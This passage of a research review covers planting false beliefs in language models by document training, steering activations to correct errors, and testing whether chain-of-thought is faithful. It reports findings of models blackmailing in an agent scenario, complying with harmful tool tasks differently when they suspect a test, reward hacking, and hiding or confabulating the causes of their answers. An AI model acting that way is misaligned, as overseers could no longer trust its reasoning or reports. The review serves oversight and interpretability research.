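Each new claim normally requires a new round of training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would adopt any claim placed in a tagged part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim inside the tag before each document, and then tested the model on claims it had not seen in training.

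An answer counted as showing belief if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The 0.65 may include some answers that did cite the prompt, because the paper elsewhere reports a rate of about 0.54 without them. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, but the rate also rose on false claims from two public datasets, from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

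The model was less likely to maintain these beliefs when challenged. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references contradicted the claim. The model kept the claim after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single claim kept it more often.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt in its answer or reasoning. The share of conversations in which it kept the claim rose to 55%, and it cited the prompt less often in other tests. But this reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model could have earned it by learning not to mention where the claim came from, without treating the claim any more like knowledge.

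To get evidence that the reward hadn't targeted directly, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into the words they point towards. They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". Just after the original model read a false claim in the tag, the count averaged 0.53. In the document-trained model it averaged 0.01, about the same as for true claims.

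However, training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, so the model may have become less sensitive to falsehood there in general. The lens also did poorly at predicting which claims the model would keep. Before reinforcement learning, a claim's count had almost no correlation with how often the model kept it (0.03). Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to keep claims with higher counts less often.

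The method also looks less promising in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of unseen claims, but it acted without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It seems to have mostly followed the tag as an instruction. With ordinary document training, however, Slocum and colleagues found that larger models adopted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

### Effects on other beliefs

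Like weight edits, document training can have unwanted ripple effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The table shows the average probability each kind of model assigned to "real".

| Model | Real things | Famous fiction | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false claim | 0.963 | 0.063 | 0.343 |
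| Trained to adopt claims from the prompt | 0.958 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The figures for real things come from the comparison with invented ones. Training on one false claim made models much more likely to accept unfamiliar invented things as real, although they still recognised most famous fiction as fictional. Three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no clear damage, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. The model trained on many claims did better, possibly because its training also included true facts and ordinary instructions.

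Accurate documents might cause less of this damage. But the synthetic documents often contain made-up researchers and institutions, and a correction written in the same way could teach the model those along with the right fact.

Document training can also make a model bring up the implanted topic too often. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a model trained on a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentions the drug when a user asks how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The tag and the web pages made such unprompted mentions less common but did not eliminate them. These mentions may also have raised the generality scores, since the judge could count a mention of the claim as a sign of belief.

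*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, models' opinions shifted less on topics further from the training material. The training still influenced their behaviour on a task that measured gender bias.

### Correcting a mistake instead of planting one

These studies mostly implant falsehoods because the researchers want to test models under controlled beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used 20 true claims as a control for the probes, but didn't measure whether those claims improved the model's behaviour.

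A true correction should have some advantages, since it would fit with the model's other knowledge and reliable web pages would support it. But a claim's plausibility to the model predicted success, and the right answer may seem implausible to a model that is confidently wrong. A fair test would start with mistakes a model already makes, train it on accurate documents, and count how many of the actions that depend on those mistakes become right and how many unrelated actions become wrong.

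Some evidence suggests that training on documents can change a model's behaviour even when the documents don't demonstrate that behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their specification, a text that sets out how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. This substantially reduced harmful behaviour in agent tests. Models given identical alignment training could also adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. However, the documents didn't correct a factual error, and the method relies on the alignment training that follows.

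In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this, without showing examples, could make the behaviour either more or less common.

Sutradhar and Roger tested a belief about the model's own situation in the blackmail scenario described earlier. They used the 27-billion-parameter model trained to adopt claims from its prompt, after reinforcement learning. The model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs when the tag said the scenario was a real deployment, and in 13 of 120 without that statement, which is not a clear difference. Even without the statement, the model rarely suspected a test, so there was little suspicion to remove.

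The training itself was associated with a much larger change. With no added claim in either case, the untrained model blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in 33 of 240. A study that only compared an agent's behaviour before and after document training could therefore attribute a change to a new belief when it came from the training as a whole. The study would also need a comparison model trained in the same way on documents about something else.

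## Can changing the internal representation of a belief correct the action?

Altering a model's activations while it runs can change what it does, but researchers have rarely corrected errors this way without creating new ones. In a test of four methods on missed medical emergencies, the best fixed about a quarter of the errors. Some edits in other studies had much larger effects, but several also changed behaviour that had been correct.

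### Probes and steering

The simplest probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at some point in the model, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A total above zero counts as "yes", for example "this patient is in danger". Steering changes the activations themselves:

h becomes h + αv

Here v is a direction (a list of numbers as long as h) and α is the strength. Researchers often find v by averaging the activations over cases where the model has the belief and subtracting the average over cases where it doesn't.

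A simplified model shows why a good probe doesn't guarantee good steering. Suppose the log-odds of an action are u·h, where u describes how strongly the rest of the model responds to each activation. Steering changes them to

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

A probe gives no information about u. If u·v is zero, steering has no effect on the action at any strength, even if v encodes the belief perfectly. In that case, the belief may be decodable only because the input contained the relevant words. If u·v isn't zero, steering shifts every case by the same amount, so making a model catch more emergencies also makes it raise more false alarms. In real models the shift varies from case to case, but the experiments show signs of both problems.

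In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an example of a belief that can be decoded from a model but that the model doesn't use. They asked models whether various situations were tests or real use, then reworded the questions. Rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of situation almost perfectly.

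### Four methods on 400 medical cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods could correct errors in medical triage. Of their 400 short cases, 144 described a hazard that needed action and 256 were benign. One physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The model gave free-text advice, and a program counted a hazard as caught if the advice contained a phrase such as "call 911".

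Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it scores a random hazard above a random benign case. The researchers then tried to turn that apparent knowledge into better advice:

- Concept steering used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has an internal layer of 33,732 medical concepts. The researchers overwrote the values of 20 concepts related to the hazard, much as a person overwrites concepts in an image model.
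- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. The researchers raised the 20 features most associated with hazards.
- Activation patching, in this study, meant adding the average difference between the activations for caught and missed hazards at layer 22.
- The "truthfulness" direction came from the same calculation at layer 23. Despite its name, the researchers didn't derive it from true and false statements.

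The table shows how many missed hazards each method fixed and how many correct detections it broke. The last column gives the same counts for random concepts, features or directions.

| Method | Fixed | Broken | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 broken |
| Concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | None reported |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
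| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Truthfulness direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 fixed, 7 broken |
| Truthfulness direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

The best result, in the last row, has no control at the same strength because the researchers ran out of computing time. At strength 5, a random direction fixed 3 misses and broke 9 detections, while the truthfulness direction fixed 10 more than it broke, so the truthfulness direction probably does more than a random one. But the paper doesn't count false alarms among the 256 benign cases under steering, so the net gain of 15 cases may have come with more false alarms. The researchers also seem to have calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, which could inflate the result.

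### Objections to the triage study

The study's evidence that the model represents the hazards internally is weaker than the probe's 98.2% AUROC suggests. The probe already scored 96% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The physician-written half of the cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, so a probe that detected only who wrote each case would score about 83%. The paper's subtraction of the 45% detection rate from the 98.2% AUROC also doesn't give a meaningful gap, because the two measure different things.

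Keyword scoring is a serious problem too. With a more flexible list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and its misses fell from 79 to 39. About half of the original misses may have been good advice that the original list didn't match, and steering could have turned some of them into detections just by changing the wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring affects steered and unsteered answers alike. That supports the comparison with random directions, but it doesn't make the individual counts reliable.

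The concept-steering result is weak evidence about concepts that a model actually uses. More than 99.9% of Steerling's concept values were below 0.01, and the researchers conclude that the concept layer contributed almost nothing to the output. Steerling flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases, so it barely distinguished them even before steering. The paper's "best" setting suppressed the hazard concepts, whereas an overseer would try raising them, but raising them did no better. Steerling also seems to have sampled its answers in this test. If so, some verdicts would have changed on a rerun even if the edit had no effect.

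The sparse autoencoder was probably poor. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 token activations, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is a lot for a method meant to isolate a few meaningful ones. They suggest the edit had no effect because later layers compensated for it. However, writing an imperfect reconstruction back into a model would normally change at least a few answers, even with random features, so the edit may not have been applied at all.

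Both models are small, and larger ones might respond differently. The study is good evidence that a high probe score doesn't make errors easy to fix, but it doesn't establish a general limit on steering.

### Making a model doubt its answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, had much more success changing behaviour. They studied retraction, in which a model takes back an answer it has just given. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it gives a different birthplace when asked directly. They kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong in this way. Even so, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters retracted at most 26% of them.

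The researchers trained a probe on unrelated trivia questions to detect whether the model "believed" its answer. The probe was poor at predicting which answers were right but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. The researchers then steered the model along this belief direction at the last token of the answer, across a range of layers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about birthplaces, with the figures for right answers calculated from the paper's precision scores.

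| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26% | 3% |
| Steered towards "this is wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards "this is right" | 1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned to judge its answers | 85% | 24% |

Steering almost completely controls whether the model retracts an answer, but it has nearly the same effect on right and wrong answers. The simplified formula predicts this for a fixed push. Fine-tuning was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones because it made the model's internal judgement of each answer more accurate.

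Steering worked partly by making the model continue past its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers, but when steered to doubt them it almost never did. If it continued, it might add the person's birthplace and detect the conflict. To test whether steering did more than this, Yang and Jia forced the model to continue by adding the word "is" after the answer. They then copied over only the information that later tokens read from the answer. This reproduced the full effect of steering on this dataset, which shows that steering had changed information used in later computation.

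Steering Llama towards doubt around the first incorrect token also led to a right answer on 38% of 188 school maths problems it had previously got wrong. Steering it towards confidence did so on 18%, so part of the gain probably came from disturbing the calculation in any way. The method relied on GPT-4.1 to find the mistake first.

### Beliefs about being tested

Changing a belief can also shift behaviour in an unexpected direction. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained probes to detect when three 32-billion-parameter models reasoned that they were being tested. They then made the models more or less "aware" by adding the probe's direction to selected weights, a method that works much like steering.

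The models' statements changed as intended. QwQ-32B, for example, suggested that it was being tested in 17.7% of cases before the edit, 0.8% after an edit towards unawareness and 57.9% after an edit towards awareness. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked the models to use a tool for harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University. These are the shares of tasks that the models carried out:

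| Model | Unedited | Less aware of a test | More aware of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

A model that suspects a test might refuse in order to pass it, or comply because a fake transcript would harm no one. The same change in belief can therefore have opposite effects, as we would expect from Herrmann and Levinstein's account of belief and goals. But the main comparison has no random-direction control, and Qwen3's compliance rose after both edits, so the edits might just have weakened its refusals. The researchers also counted any non-empty tool call as compliance. They found no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful requests.

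Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers. Steering it towards "evaluation" raised its rate of harmful answers by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered the rate by the same amount. Steering in random directions, as a control, had no such effect. Weak steering at a single layer did almost nothing in three other models.

Telling a model about its situation may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that writes a special marker depending on whether it believes it is being evaluated. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was or wasn't an evaluation had a larger effect on how often the marker appeared than steering vectors did. Stronger steering isn't always an option, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses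 at some combinations of steering strength and layer.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

If steering changes an action, the model may be working from a new belief, or it may just have become more likely to give a particular output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a test that separates these possibilities.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state, and the model writes down the state after each move. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activations at the token that records this bit to encode the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. Let s be the original state, s′ the edited state and m the next move. A model that uses the edited state should write m(s′) next, while one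 that ignores the edit should write m(s).

In two versions of the puzzle, a Qwen model followed the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had only pushed one answer. However, the model's notes still showed the old bit, so they would have misled anyone reading them.

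The researchers then examined function vectors, a common kind of steering in which v is an average of activations from runs where the model performs some task. They used one vector to make Qwen turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and another to make Llama translate English into Spanish. For comparison, they copied activations from a run with correct examples into the chosen layer and all later ones. Steering produced 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

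However, these vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the activations in the two runs. When scaled down to that typical size, they produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying in the natural activations at only the chosen layer also produced less than 2%. In Qwen, vectors of the same size in three other task-related directions worked at least as well as the intended one. The vectors changed the answer without recreating the model's normal state at that layer during the task.

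We could apply the same test to the agent that archives unlocked files. Suppose an edit changes its representation of beta.log from locked to unlocked. The agent should then move the file if its task is to archive unlocked files, but lock it if its task is to lock unlocked files. If it moves the file in both cases, the edit has changed the agent's command without changing its belief about the file.

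The positive result comes from an artificial puzzle, and the researchers had trained the models to write and update its state. A fact that a model has only read in a prompt may not be stored in such a clear location.

### Injected beliefs that models defend

An edit can also change what a model says it is doing. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the activations of six reasoning models so that they mistook the topic of a request. When asked for a haiku about a cellphone, a model would reason about quarks and write a haiku about a quark. When told to repeat its instructions word for word, it would say that the user had asked for a quark haiku.

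The models reported the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems were easy to score, 95 of 96 poems were about the injected topic. Warnings in the prompt made little difference. Even when a warning named the true topic, only 3% of poems were about the true topic alone, though some models tried to cover both.

After a warning, one 7-billion-parameter model invented a story about the user in 29% of its reasoning texts, such as that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. The rate was highest, at 46%, when the warning named the true topic. The model's attention to the true topic was also two to three times as high as without the edit, meaning that it gave that word more weight when it gathered information from the prompt. But blocking this attention didn't change the poems, so the attention is another internal signal that looks relevant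 but has no effect on the action.

An overseer who checks only whether a model's report, reasoning and action agree would find nothing wrong here. The models would presumably defend a correct belief in the same way, so their explanations don't show whether an edit corrected the belief. In tests with other instructions, such as one to write only in French, a follow-up message stating the real request restored the right output, but the model still reasoned as if the user had changed the request.

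The tasks were trivial, and Ou found only a weak effect in a model without reasoning training. Ordinary steering didn't reproduce the result. When the steering was strong enough to force a new topic, the model usually repeated itself, and it never wrote a coherent poem on that topic.

### Why some edits work better

Where an edit is made seems to matter more than how well a probe performs. The puzzle edits changed a value that the model used for its next step, and the retraction edits changed what later tokens read from the answer. By contrast, Steerling's concept layer barely contributed to its output. Okcu and colleagues chose where to make their maze edits based on what they could decode there, and those edits were largely unsuccessful.

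The effect of steering also depends on whether the direction represents a fact or the model's response to it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied false claims inside routine requests, such as one to summarise Einstein's Nobel speech about relativity (the prize was for other work). GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of such claims when it saw them alone but only 10% when they were part of a task. The researchers then steered Qwen3.5-9B as it responded to full requests containing 134 claims that it had corrected only when it saw them alone. With a general truthfulness direction, it corrected 12.7% of them. With a direction based on the difference between correcting a claim and going along with it, it corrected 58.2%. In a separate comparison, the correction rate was 10% with a random direction and 50% with the learned one.

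The most effective direction in the triage study was also based on the model's responses, since it separated hazards the model caught from those it missed. If a model already has the right belief but doesn't act on it, steering its response may be more useful than strengthening the belief. This would correct the action without correcting a belief, but it again raises the problem of selectivity. Chen and colleagues ran their main test only on false claims, so we don't know how often the steered model would wrongly correct a true one.

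The puzzle edits avoided this problem because the researchers chose the new value separately for each case. An overseer doing the same would need to know both the right belief and where the model stores it. It may be easier to write the right belief in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that no current steering method balanced effectiveness and side effects better than prompting in either model tested. Chen and colleagues found steering more effective than an instruction to check facts, which led Qwen to correct 20.5% of the false claims. But steering also lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 77.6% to 61.0%.

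## What does causal dependence show about faithfulness?

When an edit to a model's reasoning changes its answer, the answer depends on that reasoning. This is only partial evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because the answer can have other causes that the text leaves out. If the edit leaves the answer unchanged, that is only weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the text may accurately describe a calculation the model also carries out internally.

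### Four separate claims

A researcher who reports that a model "uses" its reasoning could mean four different things, and each can be true when the other three are false. In the earlier problem, a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 18. The model writes "5 × 12 = 60" and answers 42. The examples here assume, unless noted otherwise, that the model would not mention this line if someone asked how it got the answer.

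- The answer needs the text. The model gets the sum wrong if it has to answer immediately, but it gets 42 after any text of the same length, even a row of dots. It only needs the extra computation.
- Changing the text is enough to change the answer. The model would get 42 with no reasoning at all, but a line of gibberish makes it answer 40. It is reacting to the disruption, not to a claim about pens.
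- The content has an effect. Writing "60" raises the model's confidence in 42 from 90% to 97%, and changing it to "50" lowers it to 80%. The number matters, but the model answers 42 every time.
- The model reports the influence. It explains that it subtracted 18 from the 60 it had written, although it would have answered 42 whatever the line contained.

Deleting a model's reasoning tests whether the answer needs it. Editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as predicted tests whether the content matters, but neither method tests what the model would report.

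Definitions of faithfulness combine these claims in different ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that each step matter to the answer, that the answer result from the reasoning, and that the text include every important cause. They also say the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly.

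Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use three conditions. For a prompt P, reasoning C and answer A, they require:

H(A | C) is low (sufficiency)

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0 (completeness)

A depends causally on C (necessity)

H(A | C) measures how uncertain someone who has read only the reasoning would be about the answer. I(P; A | C) measures how much also reading the prompt would reduce that uncertainty. The three conditions are logically independent, and an edit test checks only necessity.

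Jia and colleagues' results show how easy it is to confuse dependence with disclosure. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so the researchers treated Qwen as the more faithful. But when they stopped the answer from drawing on the reasoning, Qwen's answers shifted less than DeepSeek's. They conclude that this measure of necessity is biased, and a gradient-based measure did rank the models as they expected. But Qwen may depend less on its reasoning even though it acknowledges hints more often, in which case the first measure was right.

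### Dependence without disclosure

Research on undisclosed influences goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Barez and colleagues describe one of its tests, which reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position without ever mentioning the pattern in their reasoning, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

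That test put the influence in the prompt and looked for it in the reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, instead edited the reasoning itself and then asked the model about the influence. They used 50 requests for which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein in response to "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They inserted a first-person instruction into the model's reasoning to leave that item out, along with a reason. The extreme reason was hatred of humans, and the plausible one for leaving out Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

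The model finished its reasoning and gave its list, and was then asked why the item was missing. Each model answered each request 100 times per condition. Without an insertion, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
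| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text strongly affected the lists, but the models usually gave another reason for the omission, such as trying to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B was a partial exception. It disclosed the plausible reason about four times as often as the extreme one.

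The true disclosure rates may be higher. An explanation counted only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, which excluded vaguer admissions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the follow-up question went to every response or only to those that left the item out. If it went to every response, the total behind DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% includes many cases with nothing to disclose, and its rate among actual omissions could be as high as 63%. The same adjustment would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

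The models may also have treated their reasoning as confidential. In a case study in the same paper, the system prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that users couldn't see its reasoning without its permission. A disclosure quoted from the main experiment also refers to a "private" section, so that experiment may have used a similar prompt.

Another problem is that each insertion combined an instruction with a reason. Both Qwen models usually left the item out whichever reason they were given, so the instruction may have been the main cause. If it was, an explanation that didn't mention hatred of humans wasn't omitting the real cause. But "my reasoning told me to leave Einstein out" would still have been more accurate than an explanation about covering different fields.

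A model's reasoning can also pass on an influence that it never names. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured this with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Let x be the question without the hint, c the reasoning the model wrote for it, and c_h the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. With p as the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is the average of

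p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

For the professor hint, this was reliably above zero in all three main models on all three datasets. Macar and colleagues' experiment with transplanted reasoning gave a similar result. So the text carried some of the hint's influence even though it didn't mention the hint. In some cases it may have done so just by stating the hinted answer.

The paper argues that such omissions often make reasoning incomplete rather than false. When Gemma 3 4B answered a question 16 times, there was almost a 90% chance that at least one response mentioned the professor. But repeated sampling hardly helped the smaller models when the hints were less conspicuous. An overseer who reads only one response may also still miss the hint.

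Some influences don't pass through the meaning of the words a model writes. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge people's accounts of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the person writing was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% in a small Gemma model. A search of 500 responses from each model found that at least 113 of DeepSeek's and at least 4 of Gemma's explicitly acknowledged the suggestion.

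The researchers then kept the wording of each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. Much of the difference came through activations at the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. A supervisor who corrected the sentences would have no obvious place to correct this influence.

### Independence without unfaithfulness

Suppose the model calculates internally that there are 60 pens, writes "5 × 12 = 60", and then subtracts 18 from the internal value. The written line accurately describes the calculation. If someone changes the written 60 to 50, the model still answers 42, so the line would have no effect by the standard of an edit test.

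Researchers disagree about whether a reasoning step can be faithful if changing it doesn't change the answer. Barez and colleagues consider a step irrelevant, and therefore not faithful, if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, instead ask whether the text accurately describes the computation, so a step can be faithful without being a cause of the answer. They also hold that reasoning must be faithful if every step in it is a cause, whereas Barez and colleagues say it could still leave out other important causes.

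The disagreement matters for corrections because an accurate description that plays no causal role could help a supervisor diagnose a mistake, but editing the description wouldn't fix it.

An edit test also can't distinguish an accurate description from an invented one if neither affects the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Researchers had to examine the model's internal features to discover the mismatch.

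Another approach is to remove the knowledge behind a step, so that the model can't simply recover it from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, did this with four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with written reasoning, which the researchers split into sentences.
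2. For one sentence at a time, they train the model to give its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers a lower probability. A penalty limits other changes.
3. They ask the question again, this time without any written reasoning.
4. If the answer changes after the removal of any one sentence, they count the reasoning as faithful.

The training left at least 94% of answers to other questions unchanged on average, and hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text did. For example, it changed 64% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers on a set of difficult science questions, while inserted mistakes changed 31%. But on one set of multi-step questions, it changed only 22% of Phi-3's answers, while inserted mistakes changed 50%.

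Tutek and colleagues treat their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer doesn't change, the training may have missed the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. A changed answer is more informative, but some reasoning sentences state the answer itself, and making those words less likely could push the model towards another option regardless of how it had reasoned.

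The method also tests something different from a text edit. The researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, so these answers didn't need the text. A change in the answer shows that the model relied on the knowledge a sentence expresses, not that it relied on having written the sentence.

### How the test affects the verdict

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching on the same problems. Each prompt listed facts about made-up names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reached at each step. For each step, the researchers also wrote a version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name and the chain ended at a different, known answer.

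In the text edit, the researchers replaced the name in the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the patching test, they left the written name unchanged and, at one layer, copied in the activations from the point in the changed version where the model had written the other name. In both tests, they counted only changes to the predicted answer.

Qwen3-4B switched to that answer after 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of patches. On matched cases, the gap was 11.4 percentage points. It was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two-step chains compared with 6.6 points for six-step chains. In Qwen3-1.7B, text edits succeeded 67.6% of the time and patches 54.8%.

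The controls support the claim that the model used the particular name. Patching a random position in Qwen3-4B produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and patching after the answer never did. Patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded 83% of the time, which the researchers treat as an approximate upper limit for patching.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's answer depends on its stated steps, but the gap between text edits and patching could also mean that patching understates it. A text edit changes the name throughout the network, while a patch at one layer leaves traces of the old name in earlier layers, which can still affect later tokens. Some patches also lost part of a name because the two names differed in length. Text edits exceeded the supposed 83% ceiling, so the two methods don't share a scale. The study used only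 artificial lookups and two small models from one family.

Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, found that text edits can instead understate dependence. They gave gpt-oss-20b problems adding two three-digit numbers, with reasoning in a fixed format based on the model's usual style. In the chain "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541", for example, they changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next sum became 641. Across 256 problems, the next sum changed to match this kind of edit 21.1% of the time.

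They then repeated the edit while holding the model's attention fixed. The sum followed the edit 73.3% of the time with attention patterns copied from unedited problems, but only 14.7% of the time with patterns from edited problems, so fixing the attention can't by itself explain the increase. The model seems to have detected the altered number and drawn its information from elsewhere. So in ordinary use, it may rely on that number much more than the original test suggests.

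When the researchers changed both copies of 511, the next sum followed the edit every time, but it did so only 9.4% of the time when they changed just the first copy and left the two contradicting each other. The one unedited copy was enough to make this step look almost irrelevant. This is a single easy task, and only a few other steps showed a similar pattern, usually a weaker one.

The two studies probably point in opposite directions because the context around the edits differed. In the lookup task, the researchers deleted the text after the edit, and the prompt contained the facts needed to continue from the new name. In the addition task, the old number was still next to the edit, and the model could work out the right sum anyway. So no fixed adjustment would convert the result of a text edit into a measure of how much the model truly depends on a step.

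The same problem arises when *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes reasoning steps. It reports that 91% of DeepSeek-R1's steps were necessary on school maths problems, compared with 37% of a MiniMax model's. The paper treats such figures as causal estimates only if the model responds to the shortened text as it would to genuine reasoning. If the model detected the missing steps and compensated for them, the estimates would be biased.

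Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, evaluated metrics for faithfulness using pairs of altered models that should give the same answer for different reasons. In one pair, one model was altered to give Berlin as the capital of France and the other to give London, so both should answer no when asked whether the capital is Paris. For the Berlin model, a good metric should rate the Berlin explanation as more faithful than the London one. All seven metrics they tried, including four based on Lanham and colleagues' changes to written reasoning, often did no better than chance.

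This is a serious warning, but the check is only valid if the alterations worked. Most alterations were instructions in the prompt, and the researchers usually wrote the explanations themselves. If the Berlin model still used what it had learned about Paris, neither explanation was fully faithful to it, and a good test could appear to fail.

### What each result supports

The main argument for edit tests is that they intervene, so they can rule out the possibility that the reasoning and the answer merely share a cause. A switch to a predicted answer is especially informative because a general disturbance would rarely produce it. Wang and colleagues also found some support inside the models. Keeping only the features shared by direct and reasoned answers restored the answer's full original probability on average.

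Edit tests are also more convincing on hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its answer must depend partly on what it writes, although it could also be using a shortcut it doesn't mention.

The main argument against using edits to test faithfulness is that the model may use the edited text differently from how it used its own. Edits also test only influences that appear in the text, so they cannot show that the text is complete, however many succeed.

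| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
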